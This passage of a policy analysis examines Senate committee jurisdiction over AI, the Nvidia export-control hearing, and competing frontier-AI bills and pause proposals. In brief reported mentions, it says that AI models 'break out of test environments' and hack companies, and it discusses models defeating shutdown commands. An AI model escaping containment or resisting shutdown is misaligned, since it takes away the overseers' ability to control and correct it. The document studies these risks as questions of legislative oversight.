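| Commerce | Held a hearing on AI "sandboxes" and overriding state AI laws (September 2025) | Maria Cantwell |
| Judiciary | A subcommittee heard parents describe how chatbots had harmed their children (September 2025) | Sheldon Whitehouse |
| Armed Services | Helped write a defense law that told the Pentagon to plan for advanced AI (December 2025) | Jack Reed |
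| Intelligence | Its vice chair pressed the administration on how it judges models' security risks (August 2026) | Mark Warner |
| Homeland Security | Approved a bill on how federal agencies buy and use AI (July 2024) | Unsettled, with Gary Peters retiring; Maggie Hassan is next in seniority |
| Banking | Questioned Nvidia's chief executive about chip smuggling (December 2026) | Elizabeth Warren |
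| Finance | Asked the nominee to run Medicare about AI in insurers' decisions (March 2025) | Ron Wyden |
| Health, Education, Labor and Pensions | Held a hearing on AI's uses for patients, workers and children (October 2025) | Bernie Sanders |

Jenner & Block reports that Whitehouse, a Rhode Island Democrat, plans to succeed the retiring Dick Durbin on the Judiciary Committee. CBS News' *These Massachusetts Democrats are set to chair powerful congressional committees in 2027* lists Warren among the state's likely chairs.

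Most of the existing committees' work on AI concerns its effect on something they already oversee, such as Medicare or the armed forces. This division makes sense because a senator deciding whether an insurer may use AI to refuse a claim needs to understand insurance at least as well as AI.

The boundaries are less sensible in places. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces export controls on AI chips, is part of the Commerce Department, but the Banking Committee oversees it, according to the *AI Primer for Congress* (2025) from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk. Banking has also advanced a bill on regulatory sandboxes, programs that let companies try out AI under relaxed rules, and Cruz drafted another at Commerce. The two committees have been working out similar rules for waiving regulations, though there may be good reasons to treat banks separately.

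The larger gap is in frontier AI, where no committee on the list is mainly responsible for whether a general-purpose model is safe to build. Commerce comes closest because it oversees science and technology policy and interstate commerce (Tsalidis, 2025, *Staffer's Guide to AI Policy*). But Intelligence has the classified evidence, Armed Services oversees the military's use of the same models, and Homeland Security handles cyberattacks on civilian agencies. A bill on recursive self-improvement could start at Commerce and still need help from the other three.

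### How quickly the Banking Committee acted on Nvidia

The Banking Committee's inquiry into Nvidia, which designs the most widely used AI chips, is a good recent test of how fast an existing committee can work. In November the committee sought testimony from Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick on how restricted chips had reached China and what the government had done about it.

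By November 18, both men had agreed to appear, according to the committee's chairman, Tim Scott of South Carolina, who hoped to hear from them before Christmas (Stanciuc, 2026, *'We want to know why'*). Lutnick then dropped off the witness list for the December 3 hearing. On November 23, Nvidia reinstated Huang after he had briefly left the job, and its board said it had received "input" from senior levels of the government. Hendrix and Jackson reported that Andy Kim, a New Jersey Democrat on the committee, responded by calling for Huang, Lutnick and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent to testify under oath.

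Huang testified on December 3, fifteen days after Scott announced the agreement. He told senators he believed people were smuggling computers containing Nvidia chips into China, but said the company had complied with export controls. He also disclosed that Trump had called him twice while he was out of the job, according to Mollman and Feldman's *Jensen Huang hearing* (2026).

The committee authorized a subpoena even though a White House official had said the day before that Lutnick would testify after all (CBS News, *Howard Lutnick to testify about Nvidia before Senate committee*). It can use the subpoena if he does not appear voluntarily on December 17. As of December 6, he had not yet appeared.

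This was fast work, and Republicans did much of it against a Republican administration that had supported Huang's return. Pete Ricketts of Nebraska wanted to subpoena Nvidia's board, and Katie Britt of Alabama told Huang that his support for selling older chips to China was "totally unacceptable". A select committee that began hiring staff in November could not have done better by early December.

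The case was unusually favorable for the Banking Committee, though. Export controls clearly fall under its jurisdiction, so it did not have to argue over its authority. Huang also faced questions about an undisclosed relationship with a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that Nvidia had supplied, and the scandal drew enormous attention. A Justice Department official told Newsweek that the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by Huang or Nvidia.

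Warren tried to turn the hearing back to policy. In her opening remarks, which Hendrix (2026) published in *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*, she said the main questions were how Huang had spent "years" putting national security at risk for profit and why the government had allowed it. If she is right, this went on for years while the same committee had jurisdiction. The committee could act quickly once there was a scandal, but it had not prevented the problem. Frontier AI is harder to oversee this way, because the first serious incident might do damage that a hearing two weeks later could not repair.

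Holding a hearing is also much easier than passing a law. Huang argued that American companies should be free to sell older chips abroad when the government permits it. The Banking Committee would have to decide whether it agrees, and how far a chipmaker must track its customers' customers, before it could write a strong bill.

### Expertise, duplicate work and power

Senators who defend the existing committees usually give several reasons at once, and some are better than others.

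The strongest argument for leaving AI to the existing committees is their expertise. A committee that has written export law for years knows which agency enforces it, where the last bill failed and how companies have evaded the law. A new panel could hire AI specialists, but it would have to learn trade law, medical regulation and military procurement from scratch. Congress would still need people who understand taxes if it wanted to tax AI companies to pay for retraining workers, so the argument holds even against Gallego's complaint that one committee handles jobs and another handles taxes.

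The argument is much weaker for testing frontier models, a new field in which no committee has decades of experience. Hickenlooper questioned witnesses about independent audits at the Altman hearing, but a few senators with a strong interest can't replace a staff that can judge a safety test. Commerce could hire such a staff without a select committee if the Senate gave it the money.

It is reasonable to worry that a select committee would duplicate other committees' work, but the present system already has this problem. Huang spent more than 11 hours with House investigators on December 1 and then covered much of the same ground at the Senate two days later. A Senate AI committee might have called him a third time. But House leaders limited the repetition by sharing the December 1 session, which Hendrix and Jackson list as an interview for the Intelligence Committee, the Foreign Affairs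 Committee and the select committee on China. A Senate select committee would not need to add a hearing if it could share one in the same way.

In a 2024 report, the Senate AI Working Group, four senators including Schumer, asked committees to consider how AI interacts with other emerging technologies and to avoid creating "tech silos". A select committee on AI could become such a silo, since problems like AI-designed pathogens involve biology as well as computing. The warning does not rule out a select committee, but it is another reason to reserve seats for members of existing committees.

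The chairs' interest in keeping power doesn't make their arguments wrong, but it helps explain why they object before seeing a draft. Under the seniority system, senators may wait more than a decade to run a committee, and an AI panel could take a prominent subject from them in their first month as chair. Sponsors have interests too. Gallego is in his first Senate term and would normally wait a long time to chair a standing committee, but a new committee would have no existing members ahead of him.

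Several likely chairs are well placed to defend their committees' authority over AI. On December 3 Schumer made Warren chair of the Democratic Steering Committee, Warner vice chair of the conference and Sanders chair of outreach, according to the Senate Democratic Caucus' *Leader Schumer Announces Historic Senate Democratic Leadership Team For The 120th Congress* (2026). The Steering Committee has traditionally handled the party's committee assignments, so Warren may help choose who serves on an AI panel. Luján became vice chair of outreach, so the proposal's sponsors will also have someone in leadership meetings.

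The timing also favors the chairs. According to K&L Gates' *Congressional Oversight Following the Midterm Elections* (2026), another law firm's guide, lawmakers will probably settle many questions about chairs, seats and possible select committees informally before the new Congress organizes. Senators who expect to chair committees can bargain over those questions together, while supporters of the AI committee still lack a common draft.

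Ignoring the committee chairs would be risky even if Schumer had the votes. Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican in the AI working group, warned in 2023 that claiming "pride of ownership" early would make it harder to get committees to accept the group's ideas (Axios, *What to know about the last Senate AI forums of this year*, 2023). A select committee without legislative authority would also depend on those committees' goodwill.

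### What would make a select committee a complement

Hickenlooper's answer to the chairs is that a select committee "could complement" their work. For that to be true, several rules would have to be in the resolution, or in a written agreement among the chairs:

- **Bills.** The simplest rule would leave every bill with the committee that would receive it now. If sponsors want the select committee to report bills, they should list its subjects narrowly and set deadlines for sharing, as the Senate did for intelligence.
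- **Inquiries already under way.** Banking should keep the Nvidia case, for example, unless its chair asks for help.
- **Witnesses and documents.** The select committee should tell the relevant chair before it calls a witness, and offer a joint hearing. Each committee should be able to use what the other has obtained, subject to the rules on classified and commercial secrets.
- **A reply to recommendations.** A standing committee should have to hold a hearing or explain its refusal within, say, 60 days.

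The last rule would protect the new committee from a chair who wanted to ignore its report.

The Nvidia case shows why the wording of the resolution matters. If it gave the select committee jurisdiction over "AI and national security", both that committee and Banking could reasonably claim Huang and Lutnick as witnesses. If it instead specified "the safety of frontier models", Banking would keep the export licenses, and the select committee could study what Chinese developers had trained on the smuggled chips. The two inquiries would still overlap, but each chair would know which committee was responsible for what.

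Supporters of the existing committees could also propose a simpler alternative, in which the Homeland Security Committee's investigations subcommittee demands safety tests from an AI company and gives the results to Commerce. According to Jenner & Block, Judiciary, Banking, Commerce and Finance generally need either the senior minority member's agreement or a vote to issue a subpoena under current rules, but the chairs of Homeland Security and its investigations subcommittee can each issue one alone after notifying the senior minority member. Committees may change these rules in January. If they do not, the subcommittee could act as soon as its new chair takes over.

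That would cover much of what an investigative select committee would do, though the subcommittee has other subjects to investigate and could drop AI for something more urgent. Hickenlooper's "constant spotlight" would be the hardest part for the existing committees to match.

A draft with the rules above would answer Wyden's request for specifics and might reassure some of the incoming chairs. It should also answer Cruz's stated objection, since a panel that took no bills from Commerce would not move AI out of that committee. If Cruz still opposed it, Democrats would know that the disagreement was about AI policy and would have to look elsewhere for their four Republican votes.

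## The case for passing laws or pausing development first

The Senate will have plenty of AI bills to consider in January, however it arranges its committees. On November 6, Rozen (2026) of Reuters reported in *Democrats Planning Flood of AI Bills When They Take Control of Congress* that Democrats plan bills to require independent tests of advanced AI, protect consumers from the power costs of data centers and clarify when AI companies are liable for harm. Members of Congress have since released detailed proposals on frontier AI, and two senators want to pause its development. If Congress can already vote on rules, a select committee that spends months studying AI could delay them.

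Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, made the general case for acting quickly in a September post, *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (Schiff, 2026). He wrote that Congress had failed on both social media and foreign interference online when it left technology companies to regulate themselves. The social media comparison is a problem for Hickenlooper's argument about a spotlight, because Congress questioned the heads of those companies at many televised hearings but passed very few limits on what the companies could do.

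Some House Democrats wanted a vote on AI before the election and asked Speaker Mike Johnson, a Louisiana Republican, to delay the fall recess until Congress passed safeguards, according to CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* (2026). Johnson signaled that the House would do nothing on AI before the recess, Solender reported. He will not control the schedule next year. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, put the Democrats' majority in the new House at 259 to 173 or better, so Jeffries could bring up an AI bill in January if one were ready.

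### Four bills on frontier AI

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three of the main proposals: Schiff's MONITOR Act, a revised FRONTIER Act from Rep. Lori Trahan of Massachusetts, and the SAFE AI Act, which has House sponsors from both parties. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, require evaluations of advanced models, let the government block dangerous ones, and leave stronger state laws in place. The fourth main proposal, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act from Hawley and Blumenthal, is more than a year old and would give the job to the Energy Department.

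| Bill | Who is covered | What developers must do | Who enforces it | Penalty | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MONITOR Act | Developers of advanced models | Get approval before release, with testing by independent organizations | New Commerce regulator | No release without approval | Introduced in the Senate on December 3 |
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Developers of models above a computing threshold, in the July version | Undergo independent evaluation, with no binding federal safety standards | New Commerce regulator | Government can block a dangerous model | Revised text released; July version still in House committees |
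| SAFE AI Act | Frontier developers | Meet government standards and admit government evaluators | Commerce Department | Civil penalties, blocked releases and liability to third parties | Discussion draft |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | Developers of models above a computing threshold | Submit models for government testing before release | Energy Department | At least $1 million a day | In the Senate since September 2025 |

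All of these bills will expire on January 3, when the current Congress ends. Sponsors can easily reintroduce them, but each bill must then start the committee process over.

**MONITOR.** Schiff's bill is the closest of the four to how the government approves airplanes, because a company could not release an advanced model without permission. It would be a smaller change than it sounds. Hashim and colleagues think the bill would in effect write the Trump administration's current approach into law, and the White House has already told frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors by December 31. The president can drop that policy at any time, but repealing a law takes another act of Congress. The bill's drawback is that it ties approval to release, so a company might still use an unapproved model for its own research.

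The July version of Trahan's FRONTIER bill applied to any company that had trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations, according to *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), from the Office of Rep. Trahan. A cluster of 100,000 chips, each completing 400 trillion operations a second, would reach that total in about 29 days. Substantial modifications count toward the total, so a company could not stop just short of the limit and finish training the model under another name. Companies that spend the most on AI fall into higher tiers.

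The July text had strong disclosure requirements. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on it, reports that developers would have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, down from 15 days in an earlier draft. Three of the four kinds of incident do not require actual harm, so the regulator would learn of near misses. Large developers would also appear in a public registry and tell the Commerce Department who owns them. But the commentary objects that the government would receive a lot of information and still be able to act only on large events.

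The biggest weakness of Trahan's revision is that it still has no binding federal safety standards. In their September letter to the Senate, the advocacy groups organized by ARI asked for standards set by "the government, not AI companies", mandatory independent audits, and freedom for states to go further. FRONTIER does well on audits and state freedom, but falls short on standards because an evaluator could find that a company had followed its own safety plan perfectly even if the plan was inadequate.

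Democrats Sara Jacobs of California and Don Beyer of Virginia wrote the **SAFE AI** bill with Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before release or internal use. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, Jacobs complains that companies write their own rules while their models "break out of test environments" and hack other companies. The bill would make developers liable to third parties for AI actions the developers did not intend. If an AI agent broke into a hospital's network while doing an unrelated task, the hospital could sue the company that built the agent.

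It is also the only one of the three Commerce bills to directly address recursive self-improvement. Under the bill, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, could make companies specify and keep to "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities". CAISI could instead limit what goes into development or require a certain level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues conclude that CAISI could use these powers to ban fully automated AI research.

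This solves a drafting problem by letting Congress leave the choice between limiting growth and limiting computing power to CAISI, which could revise that choice as the evidence improved. The agency would also have enormous power over the industry, with little guidance from Congress on how to use it.

SAFE's worst feature is its timetable. The commerce secretary could almost immediately issue emergency orders to halt a model, but most of the other measures would not start for 18 months. A senator who supports the bill because AI is moving too fast for a select committee should find that delay hard to accept.

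Hawley and Blumenthal's **Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act** would require the most powerful developers to submit their models to the Energy Department before putting them on the market, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. The bill also uses 10²⁶ operations as its threshold. Its minimum fine is $1 million a day. A company with $20 billion in annual revenue takes in about $55 million a day, so it could treat that fine as a cost of doing business. The department would need to go well above the minimum to deter a company of that size.

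The two senators have been pushing for action on this bill longer than anyone has on the other three bills. In the September letter that Solender obtained, they wrote that "Congress cannot delay legislating to address frontier AI risks much longer" and added that industry-led evaluations were not enough.

### Are the bills ready?

These bills are not finished enough to support the case for voting on them first. SAFE is a discussion draft, and Beyer said in November that the sponsors were still seeking input from experts "in coordination with committees of jurisdiction". MONITOR is only days old. The Hawley and Blumenthal bill's text is stable, but it predates the incidents that made frontier AI urgent in Congress this summer.

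FRONTIER has received the most work, and its history is good evidence that Congress can write detailed AI law without a select committee. Trahan and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, circulated a draft, took comments and introduced a new version on July 23. Scott Peters, a California Democrat, credited researchers and civil society groups with improving it and said the "process worked", according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, from the Office of Rep. Obernolte. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists the bill's referral to the House Energy and Commerce and Science committees, and no later action.

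But the process also lost some support. Peters had praised the July bill for offering uniform rules "instead of a fifty-state patchwork", but Trahan's revision would let states set stricter rules. Obernolte has not formally signed on to the new version, though Trahan says the two are still talking.

Two smaller bills would be easier to pass quickly:

- The AI Kill Switch Act would make developers of the most powerful systems keep the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut them down, according to *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), from the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu. Nathaniel Moran, the bill's other sponsor, is a Texas Republican.
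- The Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act would direct CAISI to track how far AI systems can develop their successors. The Office of Rep. Whitesides describes it as a response to a July statement in which more than 1,300 employees of AI companies asked for tools to pace automated AI development.

The monitoring bill looks particularly useful as a first step. It bans nothing, so Congress could pass it without agreeing on a limit, and any later limit would need its measurements. Those measurements would also continue after public attention moved on.

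In September, Senate negotiators were also drafting a broader bill that would have given AI companies a duty of care, meaning a legal obligation to take reasonable steps to prevent harm, and let the government block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). The draft would also have overridden state AI laws, a provision the advocacy groups opposed two days later. Senators were therefore already arguing over how, rather than whether, to regulate frontier AI, and a select committee formed in January would join that debate late.

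Legislating quickly also carries a risk, because AI companies know far more about the technology than the lawmakers writing the rules. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, said that the coming months would be an intense time for AI legislation and that he would advocate for strong guardrails. Thomas Massie, an outgoing Kentucky Republican, responded that technology executives write the laws that regulate them and fund the politicians who pass them, Newsweek reported. Massie has no evidence that Amodei's support is insincere, and a company's support does not make a good rule bad. Still, a committee with subpoena power could check what companies say about their models before Congress relies on it.

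A law could provide some of that checking without a committee. FRONTIER would require incident reports within 72 hours whether or not a senator asked for them, while a select committee would have to know what to look for before it could issue a subpoena.

### Sanders's ban on superintelligence

Sanders thinks all of these bills are too weak. In September he and Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat in the House, unveiled the Artificial Superintelligence Ban Act, which would permanently ban superintelligence and create a Cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). He considers it irresponsible to let AI companies make their technology more powerful when their leaders admit that they only partly understand it and are losing control of it. After the election he declared AI a national emergency and told CNN that people in the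 Senate were "beginning to wake up".

The bill would permanently ban AI systems that surpass human intelligence, could overthrow a government, or have dangerous abilities such as defeating a command to shut down. It would also pause advanced AI development more generally until the new department was running and had rules and a process for reviewing models.

There is no universally accepted test for "surpassing human intelligence", since a model can outdo almost any person at one task and fail at another that a child finds easy. No one can safely test whether a model could overthrow a government, either. Resistance to shutdown is much easier to examine, because testers can order a model to stop during a long task and see what it does. If the bill moved forward, lawmakers could make the ban far more precise by basing it on testable abilities like that one.

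The rules need to be precise because the penalties are harsh. A company that broke them would face the "corporate death penalty", and a person could go to prison for up to 20 years. Courts can strike down a criminal law that is too vague for people to know what it forbids. An engineer would need to know whether a project was a crime before starting it.

The pause in Sanders's bill would give companies a strong reason to help the department open quickly, because they could not resume until its rules existed. Under an ordinary regulatory law, companies carry on as before until the agency finishes its rules, so they benefit from every delay. The danger of the pause is that opponents of AI could prolong it indefinitely by blocking the department's funding or its leaders.

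Even with everyone's cooperation, the pause would probably last more than a year. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a smaller agency that took over much of its work from existing regulators, opened a year after Congress created it in 2010. An AI department would have to hire people with rare skills, write rules from scratch and then review its first models.

Some people also doubt that the government could impose a pause. Nuala O'Connor, a technology governance expert, told Newsweek it was uncertain whether a legal mechanism exists for a mandatory industry-wide slowdown. That is a serious problem for a president acting alone, but less so for Congress, which can create the mechanism by law. Congress did something similar with nuclear technology in 1946, but no private nuclear industry existed then. AI companies have invested enormous sums in work that Sanders would stop, and they would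 sue.

### Slotkin's pause

In an interview on December 6, Slotkin called for a pause of her own, effective immediately, on developing the most advanced models, building data centers and selling powerful chips to China, as Popli (2026) reported in *Slotkin Calls for Pause on Advanced AI Development, Chip Sales to China*. She presents it as a matter of national security. She argued that the country has experience with dangerous new technologies and knows how to put "left and right limits" around them.

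The pause on model development would be the hardest of the three parts to enforce. Inspectors can see a data center going up, and exporters already need licenses for many advanced chips, but model development takes place inside existing buildings on chips that companies already own. Enforcing only the construction pause would satisfy many of the voters who oppose local data centers, but companies could keep training models in existing ones. To stop that, the government would need to inspect how companies use their computers, or set a limit on training runs like the threshold in the Hawley and Blumenthal bill.

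A pause on advanced models also needs a condition for ending it. Sanders's pause lasts until a regulator is ready, so companies at least know what has to happen. If Slotkin turned her proposal into a bill, she would need a similar condition, such as a successful independent test or an agreement with other countries.

### The objection about China

Johnson gave the usual objection in September: "We cannot put a moratorium on this because China will overlap us" (*Mike Johnson rejects AI moratorium, warns China could win AI race* (2026)). He presumably meant "overtake". If American companies stopped and Chinese companies did not, the most capable models might eventually come from China, where Congress cannot regulate them, and the United States would have lost both its lead and its influence over safety.

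Supporters of a pause have two replies to the objection that China could use it to catch up. Sanders wants the ban to apply "at home and around the world", and his bill would make it American policy to seek international agreements against superintelligence. Slotkin would cut off China's access to powerful chips to make catching up harder.

Sanders's reply has a timing problem, because his pause would start at once, while an agreement with China might take years. Trump wrote in September that President Xi Jinping had just announced that China would do nothing to stand in AI's way. If Trump's account is even roughly right, an agreement is not close. Some Democrats are pressing for one anyway. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell & Colleagues Push Trump To Negotiate AI Guardrails With Xi Jinping* describes a request from Cantwell and 16 colleagues for a formal agreement on developing,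 testing and using frontier models. An agreement on testing would be easier to reach than a ban, and could give each side practice at checking on the other.

Slotkin's reply works sooner but depends on export controls that some chips get past, as Huang acknowledged to the Senate. A ban on legal sales would still slow Chinese companies, because smugglers can't match the volume of ordinary trade. It could also push China to make better chips itself, so the delay wouldn't guarantee a lasting US lead.

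Amodei falls between the two sides. He said on X that he would be open to a verifiable pause if it was "truly global" and included China, though he thought that unlikely. Without such a pause, he wants democracies to set the pace through strong regulation while they tighten chip exports, improve security at AI companies and crack down on distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one. All three measures would also protect Anthropic from competitors. They still make sense as policy, since a slowdown is much less risky if rivals cannot copy or steal what American companies have built.

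The China objection is strongest against a long pause by the United States alone. It is much weaker against the bills in the table, most of which would delay a model's release only for as long as testing takes. Rep. George Whitesides, a California Democrat, called the choice between doing nothing and banning AI a "false choice" when he helped launch a bipartisan House caucus on AI safety. Johnson was not defending the absence of any rules either, since he proposed meeting the companies to find "the right balance".

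### What the bills mean for a select committee

Congress would need to supervise a regulator in the Commerce Department closely, especially if it could stop a company from releasing its main product. SAFE would give that power to the commerce secretary, currently Howard Lutnick. A secretary could block a model to punish a company, or let a dangerous one through to help a friend, and much of the evidence would be classified or commercially secret. Senators would need staff with security clearances who could read a safety evaluation and judge whether the decision was honest.

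The July version of FRONTIER would have made that supervision harder. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* points out that the commerce secretary would have appointed the under secretary in charge without Senate confirmation, unlike the department's other under secretaries, and suggests this was a drafting accident, because the previous version gave the duties to a lower-ranking director. Senators should fix this anyway, because a committee overseeing an AI regulator would want the leverage over the regulator's chief that the Intelligence Committee gets from handling nominations.

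The existing committees could do this work. The Commerce Committee already oversees the department and would probably handle the nomination. But if Congress chose the Energy Department, as Hawley and Blumenthal propose, the Energy Committee could claim jurisdiction, and Sanders's new department would not clearly fall under any existing committee. It would be sensible for Congress to choose a regulator before giving a select committee permanent authority over it, though it could create a temporary committee sooner.

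A select committee could also help write the law. Lawmakers have to choose between government and independent testers, decide whether the law covers internal models, and reconcile a licensing system with a bill that has no binding standards. A select committee with legislative authority could combine the proposals into one text. If it could only advise, the Commerce Committee would have to make the same choices again.

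Starting with a select committee would delay the law. Suppose Congress met Van Hollen's 100-day target by passing SAFE in mid-April 2027, and Trump signed it. The measures with an 18-month delay would begin in October 2028. If a select committee first spent six months on the bill, these measures would begin in April 2029, three months into the next president's term. The emergency powers would also begin six months later, so they would not cover current models in the meantime.

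Congress can avoid most of that delay by working on the bills during the inquiry. The Commerce Committee could start in January on independent testing and incident reports, where the drafts are furthest along, while a select committee worked out how to limit AI self-improvement. The resolution creating the select committee could state that no other committee has to wait for its findings. Senators could still use the inquiry as an excuse for delay, but the excuse would be less convincing.

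Some of the lawmakers who want the fastest action also want a new committee. Solender reported that Lieu, who sponsored the kill switch bill, privately urged House Democratic leaders to create a bipartisan select committee on AI if they won the House. Slotkin (2026) went further the day after her interview, writing that the "first step" toward real guardrails was a joint committee with "full power to pass laws" and oversee the industry. No committee can pass a law alone, so she presumably means the power to write bills and send them to both chambers. A new committee is an odd first step for someone who wants an immediate pause, because Congress would have to create it, appoint its members and hire its staff before the committee could report a bill for a pause.

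## Schumer's record on AI and his position as incoming majority leader

A new committee and a new AI law would both need time on the Senate floor, and from January Schumer will largely decide how that time is used. As majority leader in 2023 and 2024, he ran his own process on AI instead of creating a committee. It produced a great deal of discussion and a report, but very little enacted legislation. He does not appear to have said publicly whether he supports a select committee, so senators have to guess his position from that earlier effort and a few statements he made in 2026.

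### The working group and its closed forums

Schumer promised bipartisan AI legislation in April 2023 and recruited Senators Martin Heinrich, a Democrat, and Mike Rounds and Todd Young, both Republicans, to help. They first met in Schumer's office on May 17, the day after OpenAI's Sam Altman testified to the Senate, and then almost weekly, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Threat Unites Bipartisan Senate Group Helmed by Schumer*. Schumer hoped to repeat the success of the CHIPS and Science Act, the 2022 law subsidizing American chip factories, which he had negotiated with Young. But senators had been refining chip legislation for years, and they had little to build on for AI.

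In June 2023, Schumer admitted to a Washington think tank that on AI, "in many ways, we're starting from scratch." He and three other senators planned to consult experts, educate their colleagues and write the legislation. *Top Democrat Chuck Schumer calls A.I. a ‘moment of revolution’* (Jalonick, 2023) notes that Senate leaders usually leave such work to individual senators or committees. In July, Schumer predicted a legislative package within "months".

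They began with three briefings for senators that summer, the last of them classified. In the fall they hosted nine "AI Insight Forums" on subjects including jobs, elections, privacy, copyright, safety risks and national security. More than 150 people took part, including company executives, academics, union leaders and civil rights advocates. The four senators moderated the forums and invited every other senator, but closed them to the press and the public. Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and Bill Gates were due to attend the first one.

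The Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group wrote in its final report that AI "does not neatly fall into the jurisdiction of any single committee" and that it had wanted an "unvarnished discussion" among people who rarely talk to each other. It also described its work as a "complement" to the committees, the same word Hickenlooper now uses for a select committee. Schumer has therefore already accepted much of Hickenlooper's view of the problem, but in 2023 he chose a response that took no power from any committee chair and needed no vote.

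### What happened to the 2024 roadmap

The group published its report, a 31-page "roadmap", in May 2024, a year after its first meeting. In it, the senators repeatedly encouraged "the relevant committees" to consider or develop legislation. They had set out to write the legislation themselves, but the report contained no draft law.

Their most prominent recommendation was to spend at least $32 billion a year on non-defense AI. (Jalonick (2024), in *Chuck Schumer-led group calls for $32 billion emergency spending on AI*, reported the figure as a three-year total, but the roadmap gives it as an annual level.) The figure came from a commission chaired by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt. In 2021 the commission proposed doubling the government's AI spending every year until it reached $32 billion in fiscal 2026, but Congress had so far ignored the idea, according to The Washington Times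 (2024).

Congress went on ignoring it, and most of the roadmap's other requests did little better:

| What the group supported | What happened |
|---|---|
| At least $32 billion a year for non-defense AI | Congress never approved it |
| Computing power for researchers, through the CREATE AI Act | Passed committees in both chambers, then expired in January 2025 |
| AI prize competitions like those in the Future of AI Innovation Act | Senate Commerce approved the bill, which expired; sponsors reintroduced it in February 2026 |
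| Government data on how automation affects jobs | The bill it named expired in January 2025 |
| Making companies consider risks to children when they design products | The Senate passed a broader online safety bill, 91 to 3, in July 2024; the House did not vote on it |
| Action on intimate images shared without consent, and on deepfakes | The TAKE IT DOWN Act became law in May 2025 |
| Rules for high-risk uses of AI, where necessary | No general federal law |

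The TAKE IT DOWN Act is the clearest success. It makes publishing nonconsensual intimate images a crime, including ones made with AI, and requires online platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request. But the working group did not write it. Ted Cruz was its lead sponsor, Trump supported it, and it might well have passed without the working group's roadmap. It also does not require companies to check whether their AI models are safe.

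The group also wanted money for the AI Safety Institute. After Republicans won the 2024 election, Roll Call's *Schumer’s AI road map might take GOP detour* (2024) reported that lawmakers might postpone legislation on the institute because some Republicans thought its role was too broad. The Trump administration kept the institute under a new name, CAISI.

The Commerce and Homeland Security committees responded to the roadmap by approving a batch of AI bills at the end of July 2024, less than three months after it came out. In *Majority Leader Schumer Statement On The Commerce And Homeland Security Committees*, Schumer called many of them "exactly what I had in mind" when he created the group. He remained majority leader for another five months, but none of the main bills reached the president.

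The bills stalled at the stage Schumer controlled, which is awkward for anyone who wants him to run AI policy himself. His partial defense is that Democrats had only 51 seats, so a contested bill needed nine Republican votes, and Republicans controlled the House. When Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, asked the Senate to pass two bills on AI in elections by unanimous consent that July, a Republican objected. To overcome the objection, Schumer would have had to spend days of floor time on each bill in an election year, and he might still have lost.

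### Did the closed doors matter?

Hickok and Rotenberg think Schumer's biggest error came much earlier, when he did so much of the Senate's work on AI in private. They called this a "consequential mistake" in an article on November 30, the day before the leadership vote. In June 2023, before the forums began, they and the youth group Encode Justice had already written to Schumer asking for public meetings, the briefing materials, and more attention to people harmed by badly designed AI systems.

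Hickok and Rotenberg are right that the forums left a poor record. The working group published a list of participants and links to their written statements, so the meetings were less secret than the article might suggest. But a written statement contains only what a company decided to say in advance. If a senator pressed an executive on whether a model was safe, nobody outside the room can now check the answer against what the company did later. Hickok and Rotenberg point out that even the commission on the September 11 attacks held public hearings, and most of what the forums covered was much less sensitive.

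Hickok and Rotenberg are less convincing about the effects of the secrecy. Schumer blamed the failure of the AI bills on Senate Republicans, who he said had walked away from negotiations. Hickok and Rotenberg reply that secrecy contributed, because the press and the public understood little about the proposals or why Congress needed to act. It may have contributed a little, but standing committees held plenty of public hearings on AI in the same two years, including Altman's, and those did not lead to a law either.

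In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ban on state AI laws from a budget bill, which gives their argument some support. In a letter to Schumer published by the environmental group Friends of the Earth, advocates argued that technology companies have immense power "behind closed doors" but tend to lose once senators have to vote in public. If they are right, though, the remedy is more recorded votes, because opening the forums would have let people watch senators ask questions without making any senator take a side.

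The case for the forums is that they educated senators and built agreement. Schumer, in *Majority Leader Schumer Floor Remarks On The Vital All-Senators Briefing*, said the first briefing in 2023 drew a "really strong turnout from both parties" and helped "build a foundation of knowledge". Rounds told Bloomberg Government that one aim was to make senators comfortable enough with AI that "it's not a boogeyman". Turnout does not measure what senators learned, and no one seems to have checked. Still, many senators knew very little about AI in 2023, and people ask basic questions more readily off camera.

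The evidence of agreement is stronger. Two senators from each party signed the roadmap, and Young has since signed on to Hickenlooper's VET AI Act, so the working relationships continued after the forums. But they agreed mostly on the easier issues. Tech Policy Press reported that Schumer called innovation his "North Star" and said the forums had also produced a broad consensus that AI needed guardrails. The roadmap is far more definite about innovation than about guardrails. It names a spending level, but it recommends requirements for high-risk AI only "if necessary" and "case-by-case".

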